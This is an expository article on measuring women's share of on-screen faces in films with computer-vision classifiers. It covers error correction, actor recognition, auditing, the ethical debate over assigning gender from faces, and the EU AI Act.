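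Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to films, though not to gender, in *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film*. They trained a model to sort frames by how far the camera seems to be from its subject, from extreme close-up to extreme long shot, and ran it on 5,205 films. To train and check the model, annotators labelled 4,939 shots from 412 films, up to one minute per film. The best model chose the right category for 68.9% of frames and was at most one category off for 95.6%.

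That gave them only about three labelled live-action films per year, too few to correct each year separately, so they corrected each year with the labels from a 25-year window centred on it. The broad trends stayed the same, and the intervals widened slightly. A study of gender could use the same moving window instead of fixed periods, but it would smooth over sudden changes. If a classifier's errors fell quickly when studios switched from film stock to digital cameras, a 25-year window would undercorrect the years before the switch and overcorrect the years after.

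### Averaging the scores

If the classifier outputs probabilities, the team can make a simpler correction by averaging the scores instead of converting them into labels. In the corpus described earlier, 500 faces have a score of 0.8 and 1,500 have a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a female share of 25%, but the average score is (500 × 0.8 + 1,500 × 0.2) ÷ 2,000 = 35%, which is the true share.

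The average is right only if the scores are calibrated on the films themselves. If a developer calibrated them on photographs with as many women as men, the average over films with fewer women will be too high. The team needs enough human labels to check each range of scores in each period. The precision correction is a crude version of this method with two ranges of scores. It counts every female label as 0.652 and every male label as 0.155. Using five or ten ranges keeps more of the information in the scores but requires more human labels.

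A team that saves the classifier's score for every face can switch between these methods later. Bamman and colleagues released the predicted probabilities for all the shots in their camera-distance study, so other researchers can apply their own corrections.

### Retraining or replacing the classifier

Fine-tuning, or training the classifier further on frames from the corpus, reduces the errors themselves. No published study has tested this for gender in feature films, but Bamman and colleagues did something similar for recognising animated characters. Their best model picked out another image of the same character from among the faces in a film 28.7% of the time as downloaded, and 70.8% after training on labelled cartoon faces from the web.

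The researchers then trained the model on the films without labels. They could do this because two faces at least a second apart in the same face-track show the same character, and two faces in the same frame almost always show different ones. Training on tracks from other films raised accuracy by only one point, to 71.8%, while training on tracks from the same films raised it to 77.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the films under study, so a model adapted to one corpus may not keep its advantage on the next.

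Face-tracks show which faces belong to the same person but not whether that person is a woman, so fine-tuning a gender classifier also takes human labels. The team must train and audit on separate films, and should check for actors who appear in both groups, because a model does unusually well on faces it has seen. This split leaves fewer labels for the audit. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reduces this loss by dividing the labelled data into several parts, training a model on all but one part, measuring its errors on the remaining part, and repeating this for every part. In its experiments, this gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than using half the labels for training and half for correction.

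Replacing the classifier is easier, but each correction factor is valid only for one combination of model, crop margin and threshold, so the team has to measure it again after any change. This also applies to vision-language models, whose accuracy on women could change by more than 20 points with the width of the crop. A company may also update such a model during a study, so the team should record the version and keep all its answers.

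For their study of animated films, Bamman and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identify heroes and villains from plot summaries, then compared its choices with a person's for 262 characters from 30 films. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.7% for major characters but 74.8% when the test included minor ones. A team that uses a language model to label faces should test it on people in the background as well as on the stars.

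### Counting a random sample by hand

A team that wants only a single percentage may not need a classifier. If 35% of faces are women's, about 2,200 randomly chosen faces give an interval of ±2 points. If three annotators each label all of them at ten seconds per label, the work takes about 18 hours in total. Using the film classifier with the precision correction would reduce the sample to about 1,600 faces for the same interval, which saves less than five hours of labelling. If annotators label every face in random frames, the result also includes the faces that a detector would miss.

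Hand counts become impractical when a study needs a figure for every film. An interval of ±5 points takes about 350 independent faces per film. For 3,776 films, that is 1.3 million faces and about 11,000 hours of work. Faces within a film are not independent, so the study would need more than that.

In the University of California, Berkeley, announcement *With the help of AI, UC Berkeley researchers confirm Hollywood is getting more diverse* (2024), David Bamman, whose team there has built the largest film collections of this kind, recommends watching the films where a team has the capacity, because manual methods "are likely going to be more accurate." He presents automated measurement as a complement to human viewing that covers more films in finer detail.

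### Recognising the actors

Software can also identify an actor and look up that person's gender, so no gender classifier is needed. Bamman, Samberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring diversity in Hollywood through the large-scale computational analysis of film*, did this for 2,307 films (4,412 hours) released from 1980 to 2022. They took the 50 films with the highest US box office in each year and added films nominated for best picture by at least one of six organisations. They bought a copy of every film and broke the digital locks on the discs under an exemption in US copyright law.

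The pipeline worked as follows:

1. A face detector found the faces in the film.
2. The program linked overlapping boxes in successive frames into face-tracks.
3. For each track, it took the face with the highest detection confidence and used the recognition model InsightFace to turn it into a list of numbers that describes the face.
4. It did the same with the photographs of the film's cast on IMDb, and matched each track to the cast member whose numbers were closest.
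5. The researchers took each actor's gender from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. They used surveys to find out how viewers perceived each actor's race or ethnicity.

InsightFace also labels gender, but its labels were wrong for most of the "unhappy" women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. The Berkeley pipeline used the model only to compare faces, so these errors did not affect the count directly.

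To validate the pipeline, the researchers tested its two models on film images. The detector had an average precision of 86.9, and the identification of people had an F1 score of 85.2%. Mistaking one actress for another does not change women's measured share, but confusing women with men can, as can failing to identify women more often than men. Suppose 350 of 1,000 tracks show women, and the program identifies 80% of the women's tracks and 86% of the men's. Women's measured share is then 280 ÷ 839, or 33.4% instead of 35%, even though every identification is correct. The validation scores are not broken down by gender, so a team that copies the method should measure recall for each gender on its own films.

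In the camera-distance study, which used the same pipeline, women appeared in medium close-ups (from the shoulders up) 20% more often than men. Larger faces are usually easier to recognise, so the program may identify a larger share of women's screen time than of men's.

The pipeline covers only listed cast members who have photographs and leaves out most extras, so it measures something slightly different from the female face share. An extra has no correct match, so the program must either discard the face or assign it to the cast member who looks most like it. Matching is harder in older films, because the cast photographs may show actors decades older than they were in the film.

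Bamman and colleagues found that women's share of screen time stayed near 25% from 1980 to 2010 and reached about 40% in 2022. Mazières and colleagues' corrected face shares rise from 27% for 1985 to 1998 to an average of about 33% over their two middle periods and 44.9% for 2014 to 2019. Both studies show an increase, but it starts earlier in Mazières and colleagues' data. The difference may come from the films, since Bamman and colleagues chose theirs by box office and awards, while Mazières and colleagues chose films that people were sharing online. It may also come from the correction factors. Running both methods on the same films would settle this, but nobody has done it.

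A database lookup has its own errors. It gives the actor's gender, not the character's, which matters for disguises and for roles such as Bart Simpson. Wikidata entries also change when people come out as transgender or non-binary, so the camera-distance study used yearly copies of Wikidata from 2014 to 2026 and took the entry closest to each film's release. But a lookup avoids guessing anyone's gender from a face, and Dong and Wang recommend predicting gender only where no other reasonable method would bring the same benefit.

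Some teams may also be able to skip face recognition. *Scene-level movie data from Amazon X-Ray in the US market* describes a dataset that combines IMDb records with data from X-Ray, the Amazon feature that shows viewers which actors are in a scene. These lists don't include how long each face is visible, so they are better suited to studying who appears in a scene than to measuring face time.

### Animated characters

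Animated films need more work, because IMDb shows the voice actors, not their characters. Bamman and colleagues built a cast list for each of their 224 films. They collected character pictures from fan sites, and for each picture a program found the 12 most similar faces in the film. It then sorted the remaining faces into 50 groups, so that silent characters such as Sven, the reindeer in *Frozen*, would also be found. Annotators merged groups that showed the same character and removed wrong images.

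The program then compared every detected face with the average description of each character. It accepted the closest match only if the similarity was above 0.42, a threshold the researchers had tuned on labelled data. Otherwise it left the face unidentified, so it did not have to assign background animals to the cast. The main model picked the right character 77.1% of the time in the test described above. As in live action, errors affect the result only when they confuse characters of different genders.

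Male characters had about three times as much screen time as female ones over the period, as in live action, and both kinds of film began to move towards parity around 2010. These figures cover only characters with speaking roles, so they leave out silent characters, however long they are on screen. That is a reasonable limit for a study that takes gender from voices, but a team that wants each gender's share of screen time across all characters would have to decide the gender of silent ones by hand.

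### Choosing what to do

The tolerance that the team fixed before the audit decides which of these methods it needs. The team should apply the following rule to each figure its conclusion depends on, including each period in a trend:

1. **The raw share is good enough.** If the whole 90% interval for the classifier's error fits into the tolerance that the detector's error leaves, the team reports the raw share with the audit result.
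2. **The raw share fails, but the corrected one is precise enough.** The team applies the precision correction, with factors from a random sample of the same films and period, and reports both shares. The 95% interval around the corrected share must be no wider than the tolerance on either side.
3. **The corrected share is too uncertain.** The team multiplies the number of labelled faces by (interval ÷ tolerance)². The film audit's ±2.6 points against a tolerance of two means 951 × 1.3², or about 1,600 faces. If counting by hand would take few more, the team should drop the classifier.
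4. **The conclusion is about single films or small groups.** Correction factors for the whole corpus do not apply. The team labels faces from each film or group, or recognises the actors and audits that pipeline instead.

If the team lacks the resources for any of this, it has to make a weaker claim. From a share of 34.5% with an interval of ±2.6 points, it can conclude that women have less than half of the face time, but not that their share is below 36%.

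## What a good audit result does not show

If an audit result falls within the team's tolerance, the software counts women's and men's faces about as the team's annotators would have. The result applies only to that set of films, that version of the software, and faces. It also relies on the gender that annotators perceive, so it does not measure anyone's own gender, and it leaves out people who are neither women nor men. Because of these limits on measuring gender, some critics conclude that software should not assign it at all.

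### Other films and other versions

The best-documented audit covers 3,776 films that at least three people were sharing on a peer-to-peer network in December 2019. Mazières and colleagues chose this source over box-office lists because those can leave out well-known films that earned little in cinemas, but they acknowledge that people on such networks tend to be young. Their corrected share of 44.9% for 2014 to 2019 describes films this group likes and might not hold for all films released in those years.

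The selection could also distort the trend. A film from 1987 entered the corpus only if people still wanted to watch it 32 years later, while a film from 2018 had to hold their interest for only a year. If older films with large female roles lost their audience faster than other films of the same age, the corpus would understate women's share in the 1980s. An audit of frames cannot detect this, because the labels could all be correct and the bias would remain.

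An audit result can also stop being valid when a vendor changes its software. Leung, in *How can computer vision widen the evidence base around on-screen representation*, gives the example of Google, which removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image-analysis service in February 2020. Smaller changes may be unannounced, so a team can check for them by running its audit frames through the program again at the end of the study. If the labels have changed, the team has to compute new error rates and reprocess the whole corpus with a single version.

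### What a face count leaves out

In *Her* (2013), Scarlett Johansson voices one of the two main characters, a computer operating system, and never appears on screen. A face count would miss her even if it had no errors.

Leung, writing for a British research centre on the creative industries, divides representation into presence (whether someone appears), prominence (how much screen time they get and how central they are) and portrayal (what the story makes of them). The female face share combines presence with time on screen, which is only one part of prominence. It does not measure portrayal, and it counts a background face the same as the face the scene is about.

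A good audit result also does not cover people whose faces the camera does not show. A team can measure the effect of leaving them out with little extra work during the audit, by having annotators mark everyone in a frame whose face is out of view. Suppose 1,000 frames contain 350 women's faces and 650 men's, plus 90 women and 110 men seen from behind. Women are then 35.0% of the faces and 36.7% of the people. If that difference is larger than the tolerance, the study should describe its result as a share of faces and avoid the word "presence".

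Face boxes alone can't answer every question about faces. "Face-ism" is media researchers' term for the tendency of pictures to show more of a person's head and less of the body, which viewers associate with dominance. Studies have tended to find it more often in pictures of men. Mazières and colleagues compared the areas of face boxes and found almost no difference between the genders. But face-ism depends on the size of the head relative to the body, and they had no body boxes, so they caution against treating the result as a refutation.

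### Checking the count against other measures

The best way to guard against a misleading measure is to compare it with one that has different weaknesses. Several other measures of women's place in films exist. *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* cites hand counts of speaking characters, and *Beyond the spotlight*, a study of bias in film reviews, recorded the gender of the first-listed actor. The table lists these alongside the two large computer-vision studies.

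| Measure | Films | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected female face share | 3,776 shared online | 27% (1985–1998) | 44.9% (2014–2019) |
| Films that pass the Bechdel test | 2,454 of the same films | 51% (1985–1998) | 60% (2014–2019) |
| Women's screen time, from actor recognition | 2,307 popular or award-nominated | about 25% (1980–2010) | about 40% (2022) |
| Women among speaking characters | Top 100 of each year | 30% (2007) | 34% (2019) |
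| First-listed actor is a woman | 2,300 films | about 10% (1960s) | about 30% (2010s) |

All five figures rise, and because volunteers, human coders, cast databases and face software make different kinds of mistakes, this is good evidence that women's presence in films grew. The sizes of the increases can't be compared, because the measures count different things. A film can pass the Bechdel test with one short conversation, so the pass rate could rise by nine points whether women's face time rose by two points or by twenty.

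The Bechdel comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems. If volunteers rated about the same number of films from each of the four periods, the nine-point rise has a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. The rank correlation above 0.93 between the two measures covers only ten genres, and it would still be above 0.93 if the two rankings had five pairs of neighbouring genres in opposite order. The correlation could also be this high if errors varied by genre, because overcounting women in romances would only push up a genre that the Bechdel test probably ranks high anyway.

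Mazières and colleagues offer two explanations for finding a large rise where earlier studies had found little change. Their films differ from the top-grossing films and television programmes in those studies, and women's time on screen may have grown faster than their speaking time or their importance. They raise the possibility of "purplewashing", in which films show more women without giving them more influence. They do not list the correction factors as an explanation, although these may account for most of the rise.

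Running the face software on the 100 top-grossing films of 2007 and of 2019, the same films used to count speaking characters, would help to separate these explanations. If women's share of faces barely changed between the two years, the choice of films would explain most of the disagreement. If it rose by ten points while their share of speaking characters rose by four, either women gained face time faster than speaking roles or the software's errors changed. Auditing the software on films from each year could distinguish between those two possibilities.

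Single films are useful for finding errors. Mazières and colleagues list *Gravity* (2013) among the films with a female face share between 45% and 55%. Sandra Bullock is alone on screen for much of that film, so women's true share must be well above half. Her short hair and frequent helmet may have led the classifier to label her male. The precision correction also pulls extreme films towards the average. *Gravity* fails the Bechdel test too, since no two women talk to each other, but that result is correct and reflects the film's very small cast.

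A team can run the same check on thousands of films using scene-level cast data. *Scene-level movie data from Amazon X-Ray in the US market* covers 3,265 films and lists when each scene starts and ends and which characters appear in it, including those who do not speak. The team can flag every scene in which X-Ray lists an actress but the software found no female face, then watch a sample. The actress may have her back to the camera, the detector may have missed her, or the classifier may have labelled her male.

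X-Ray cannot replace the face count, because it has no screen times. In a two-minute scene with two women and a man, for example, the man's face might be visible for 80 seconds and each woman's for 20. Women would then be two-thirds of the people X-Ray lists but one-third of the face time, and both figures would be correct. Amazon also does not publish the process that produces the data. About four in five of the films date from 2010 or later, so the data are little help with older decades.

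Disagreement between two measures does not show which one is wrong, or whether either is, but it helps a team choose which films to check. The team can rank its films by the gap between the measures, watch the 20 with the largest gaps, and sort the causes into software errors and real differences. It should also watch 20 random films, because the extreme cases overstate how often the software fails. Two measures can also agree and both be wrong if they share a weakness. For example, two face-based programs that miss turned heads will both undercount whichever gender the films show more often from behind.

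### Perceived gender and people's own gender

An audit of this kind checks a classifier against annotators' perceptions. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services against people's own descriptions instead. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and kept only clear photos of a single face. The table shows the percentage of photos that each service labelled in line with the hashtag:

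| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| #man | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| #transwoman | 91 | 77 | 94 | 87 |
| #transman | 62 | 76 | 71 | 73 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The printed counts for Microsoft on #woman add up to 100 photos instead of 350.)

Scheuerman and colleagues did not ask viewers what gender they perceived in the photos, so we cannot tell from the table how many of the errors an audit of perceived gender would have counted. If annotators and the classifier both take a trans man for a woman, such an audit records a correct answer. But appearance does not explain all the errors, since the services differed by up to 17 points on the same photos of trans women, and Microsoft's service labelled a bearded trans man female.

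A classifier can pass the audit and still mislabel trans actors many times more often than other actors, because these errors hardly change the share of faces classified as female. Suppose trans actors supply 100 of 10,000 faces and the classifier mislabels 20 of them, all in the same direction. The share moves by 0.2 percentage points, which is within any tolerance a film study is likely to set.

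The zeros in the last row were certain before any test, because the services could answer only "female" or "male". A score near 0.5 does not identify a person as non-binary. Clarifai scored one photo of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An annotator's "cannot tell" does not identify non-binary people either, because it records an unclear picture or an ambiguous appearance. A study of non-binary characters has to start from scripts, credits or the pronouns other characters use. It also needs a targeted search, because few productions report such characters. Leung cites British Film Institute figures showing that, of the productions that met the institute's standard for on-screen diversity, 63% did so through gender and 1% through gender identity.

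### The case against assigning gender by face

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, objects to automatic gender recognition itself. Of 58 research papers on the subject from 1995 to 2017, 55 treated gender as having exactly two categories. In 42 papers gender could not change, and in 35 it was a matter of the body. Most of the remaining papers did not discuss these points. In one of the 58 papers, the researchers suspected that a face their program had labelled female was "a man in a wig". Keyes also examined 12 studies that had applied such software, mostly to social media users. None mentioned trans people or the limits of two labels.

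Keyes argues that a better dataset cannot fix this. Being trans means knowing that one's gender differs from the one others assigned, so Keyes calls a system that assigns gender from outside "a contradiction in terms", however many trans people its training data include. Keyes describes possible consequences, such as a bathroom camera that alerts a guard or a billboard that shows a trans man advertisements for dresses. Keyes advises against building or using the technology and recommends relying on what people say about themselves.

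The survey of papers shows what researchers assumed, and film studies can share the assumption, since a method with two labels produces findings about two genders. The harms Keyes describes, however, come mostly from acting on a label while the person is there, such as turning someone away from a bathroom, and a film count doesn't do that. The objection in principle to assigning gender from appearance remains, but how far it applies depends on what a study claims. "Women had 35% of face time" sounds like a statement about people's gender, while "viewers would take 35% of the faces for women's" is a statement about viewers. Human coders also assign gender from appearance, so anyone who rejects face classifiers on this ground alone has to reject hand counts as well.

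Keyes's alternative, self-description, suits a study of who gets cast better than a study of what audiences see. Scheuerman and colleagues instead suggest replacing gender with labels for visible features such as beards, make-up and dresses. This works for a study of make-up in films, but a researcher who then counts lipstick as a sign of a woman has recreated the gender classifier in a cruder form. Dong and Wang make the same point about hair length.

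### Illegitimate but sometimes valid

Dong and Wang accept most of this criticism but still defend some uses. They separate legitimacy from validity, which the debate tends to merge. They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they hold that every gender prediction does so to some degree. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Illegitimate predictions have no authority over how people describe themselves, but Dong and Wang allow their use where a specific purpose justifies it, and only as far as that purpose requires.

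Whether perceived gender is a valid measure depends on what is being studied. Recruiters who look at photographs online react to the gender they perceive, so perceived gender is the right measure for studying their bias, and candidates' own gender may be the wrong one. For a study of wage differences, people's own gender is the right measure instead. The writer Julia Serano distinguishes sexism against women and femininity from sexism against people who depart from gender norms. Totals of perceived gender can reveal the first kind, but they cannot measure discrimination against trans and non-binary people, and collecting them adds to that discrimination.

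This answers the claim that an illegitimate label must be useless. It also supports using perceived gender as the standard for films, since unequal face time is a fact about what audiences see. But Dong and Wang's defence of film studies is weaker than their general argument. They think the harm of misgendering applies in full to actors because actors are real people, unlike the subjects of AI-generated portraits. They add that face-based models rely on especially harmful norms.

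The first objection is too simple for acted roles. When a classifier labels a man playing a woman "female", the label may be correct for the role. When it labels a trans actress in a female role "male", the label is wrong for both her and the role. A film study can reduce the harm by publishing totals and keeping labels for named actors private. But keeping them private conflicts with the advice to release the classifier's scores so that others can correct the counts. A workable compromise is to release the number of faces in each score range for each film, without images or names.

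Dong and Wang require that the benefit be unachievable by other reasonable means. This condition is harder for film studies to meet, because hand counts and actor recognition can often replace the classifier. A classifier may still be the only affordable way to measure crowds, uncredited extras, television news and archives without cast lists. Hand counts are still partly open to the criticism, since annotators also judge by appearance, but they avoid the harms that Dong and Wang attribute to automation, such as fixed norms that people cannot contest and a false air of objectivity.

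### Tracking characters instead of classifying them

Leung proposes that software should find when each character appears and people should assign the demographic labels. To demonstrate this, Leung sampled an episode of the US comedy *Black-ish* at one frame per second, detected the faces and linked them into tracks. Characters were then labelled by hand. A prominence score gave extra weight to faces larger than those around them and to time alone on screen, and the grandmother scored highest in a 20-second clip.

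Someone still has to decide each character's gender before a team can compute women's share. But that person decides only once per character, can use the whole story as evidence, and can record "non-binary" or "not stated". Others can check and correct the decision. With 20 characters per film and one minute per character, labeling the characters in 3,776 films would take about 1,260 hours, compared with about 11,000 hours for counting faces by hand in every film.

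A 20-second clip shows the method can run but does not give an error rate. Leung expects more trouble with crowds, dark scenes and changing camera angles, and calls for research on whether detectors miss some demographic groups more than others. A grouping program can also merge a woman and a man into one character, so this method needs an audit by gender as much as a classifier does.

### The EU AI Act

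A good audit result does not show that using the classifier is legal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, and its recitals name sex as one such category. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned biometric categorisation systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sorting faces into female and male, but a team that also classified actors' race would need legal advice. Systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics count as high-risk and must meet requirements on documentation, accuracy and human oversight. It is arguable whether sex is one of these characteristics, because EU law prohibits sex discrimination, but the recital on this group refers to the sensitive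 data listed in the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not include sex. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This probably covers a classifier that a university builds for its own film study, and is less likely to cover a commercial service or a regulator's yearly monitoring. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for this group until December 2027 at the latest, so a team should check which date is in force. Data protection law applies separately, and it treats biometric data as sensitive when it is used to identify a person. Actor recognition, which Dong and Wang prefer to guessing gender from faces, may therefore need more legal care than the classifier it replaces.
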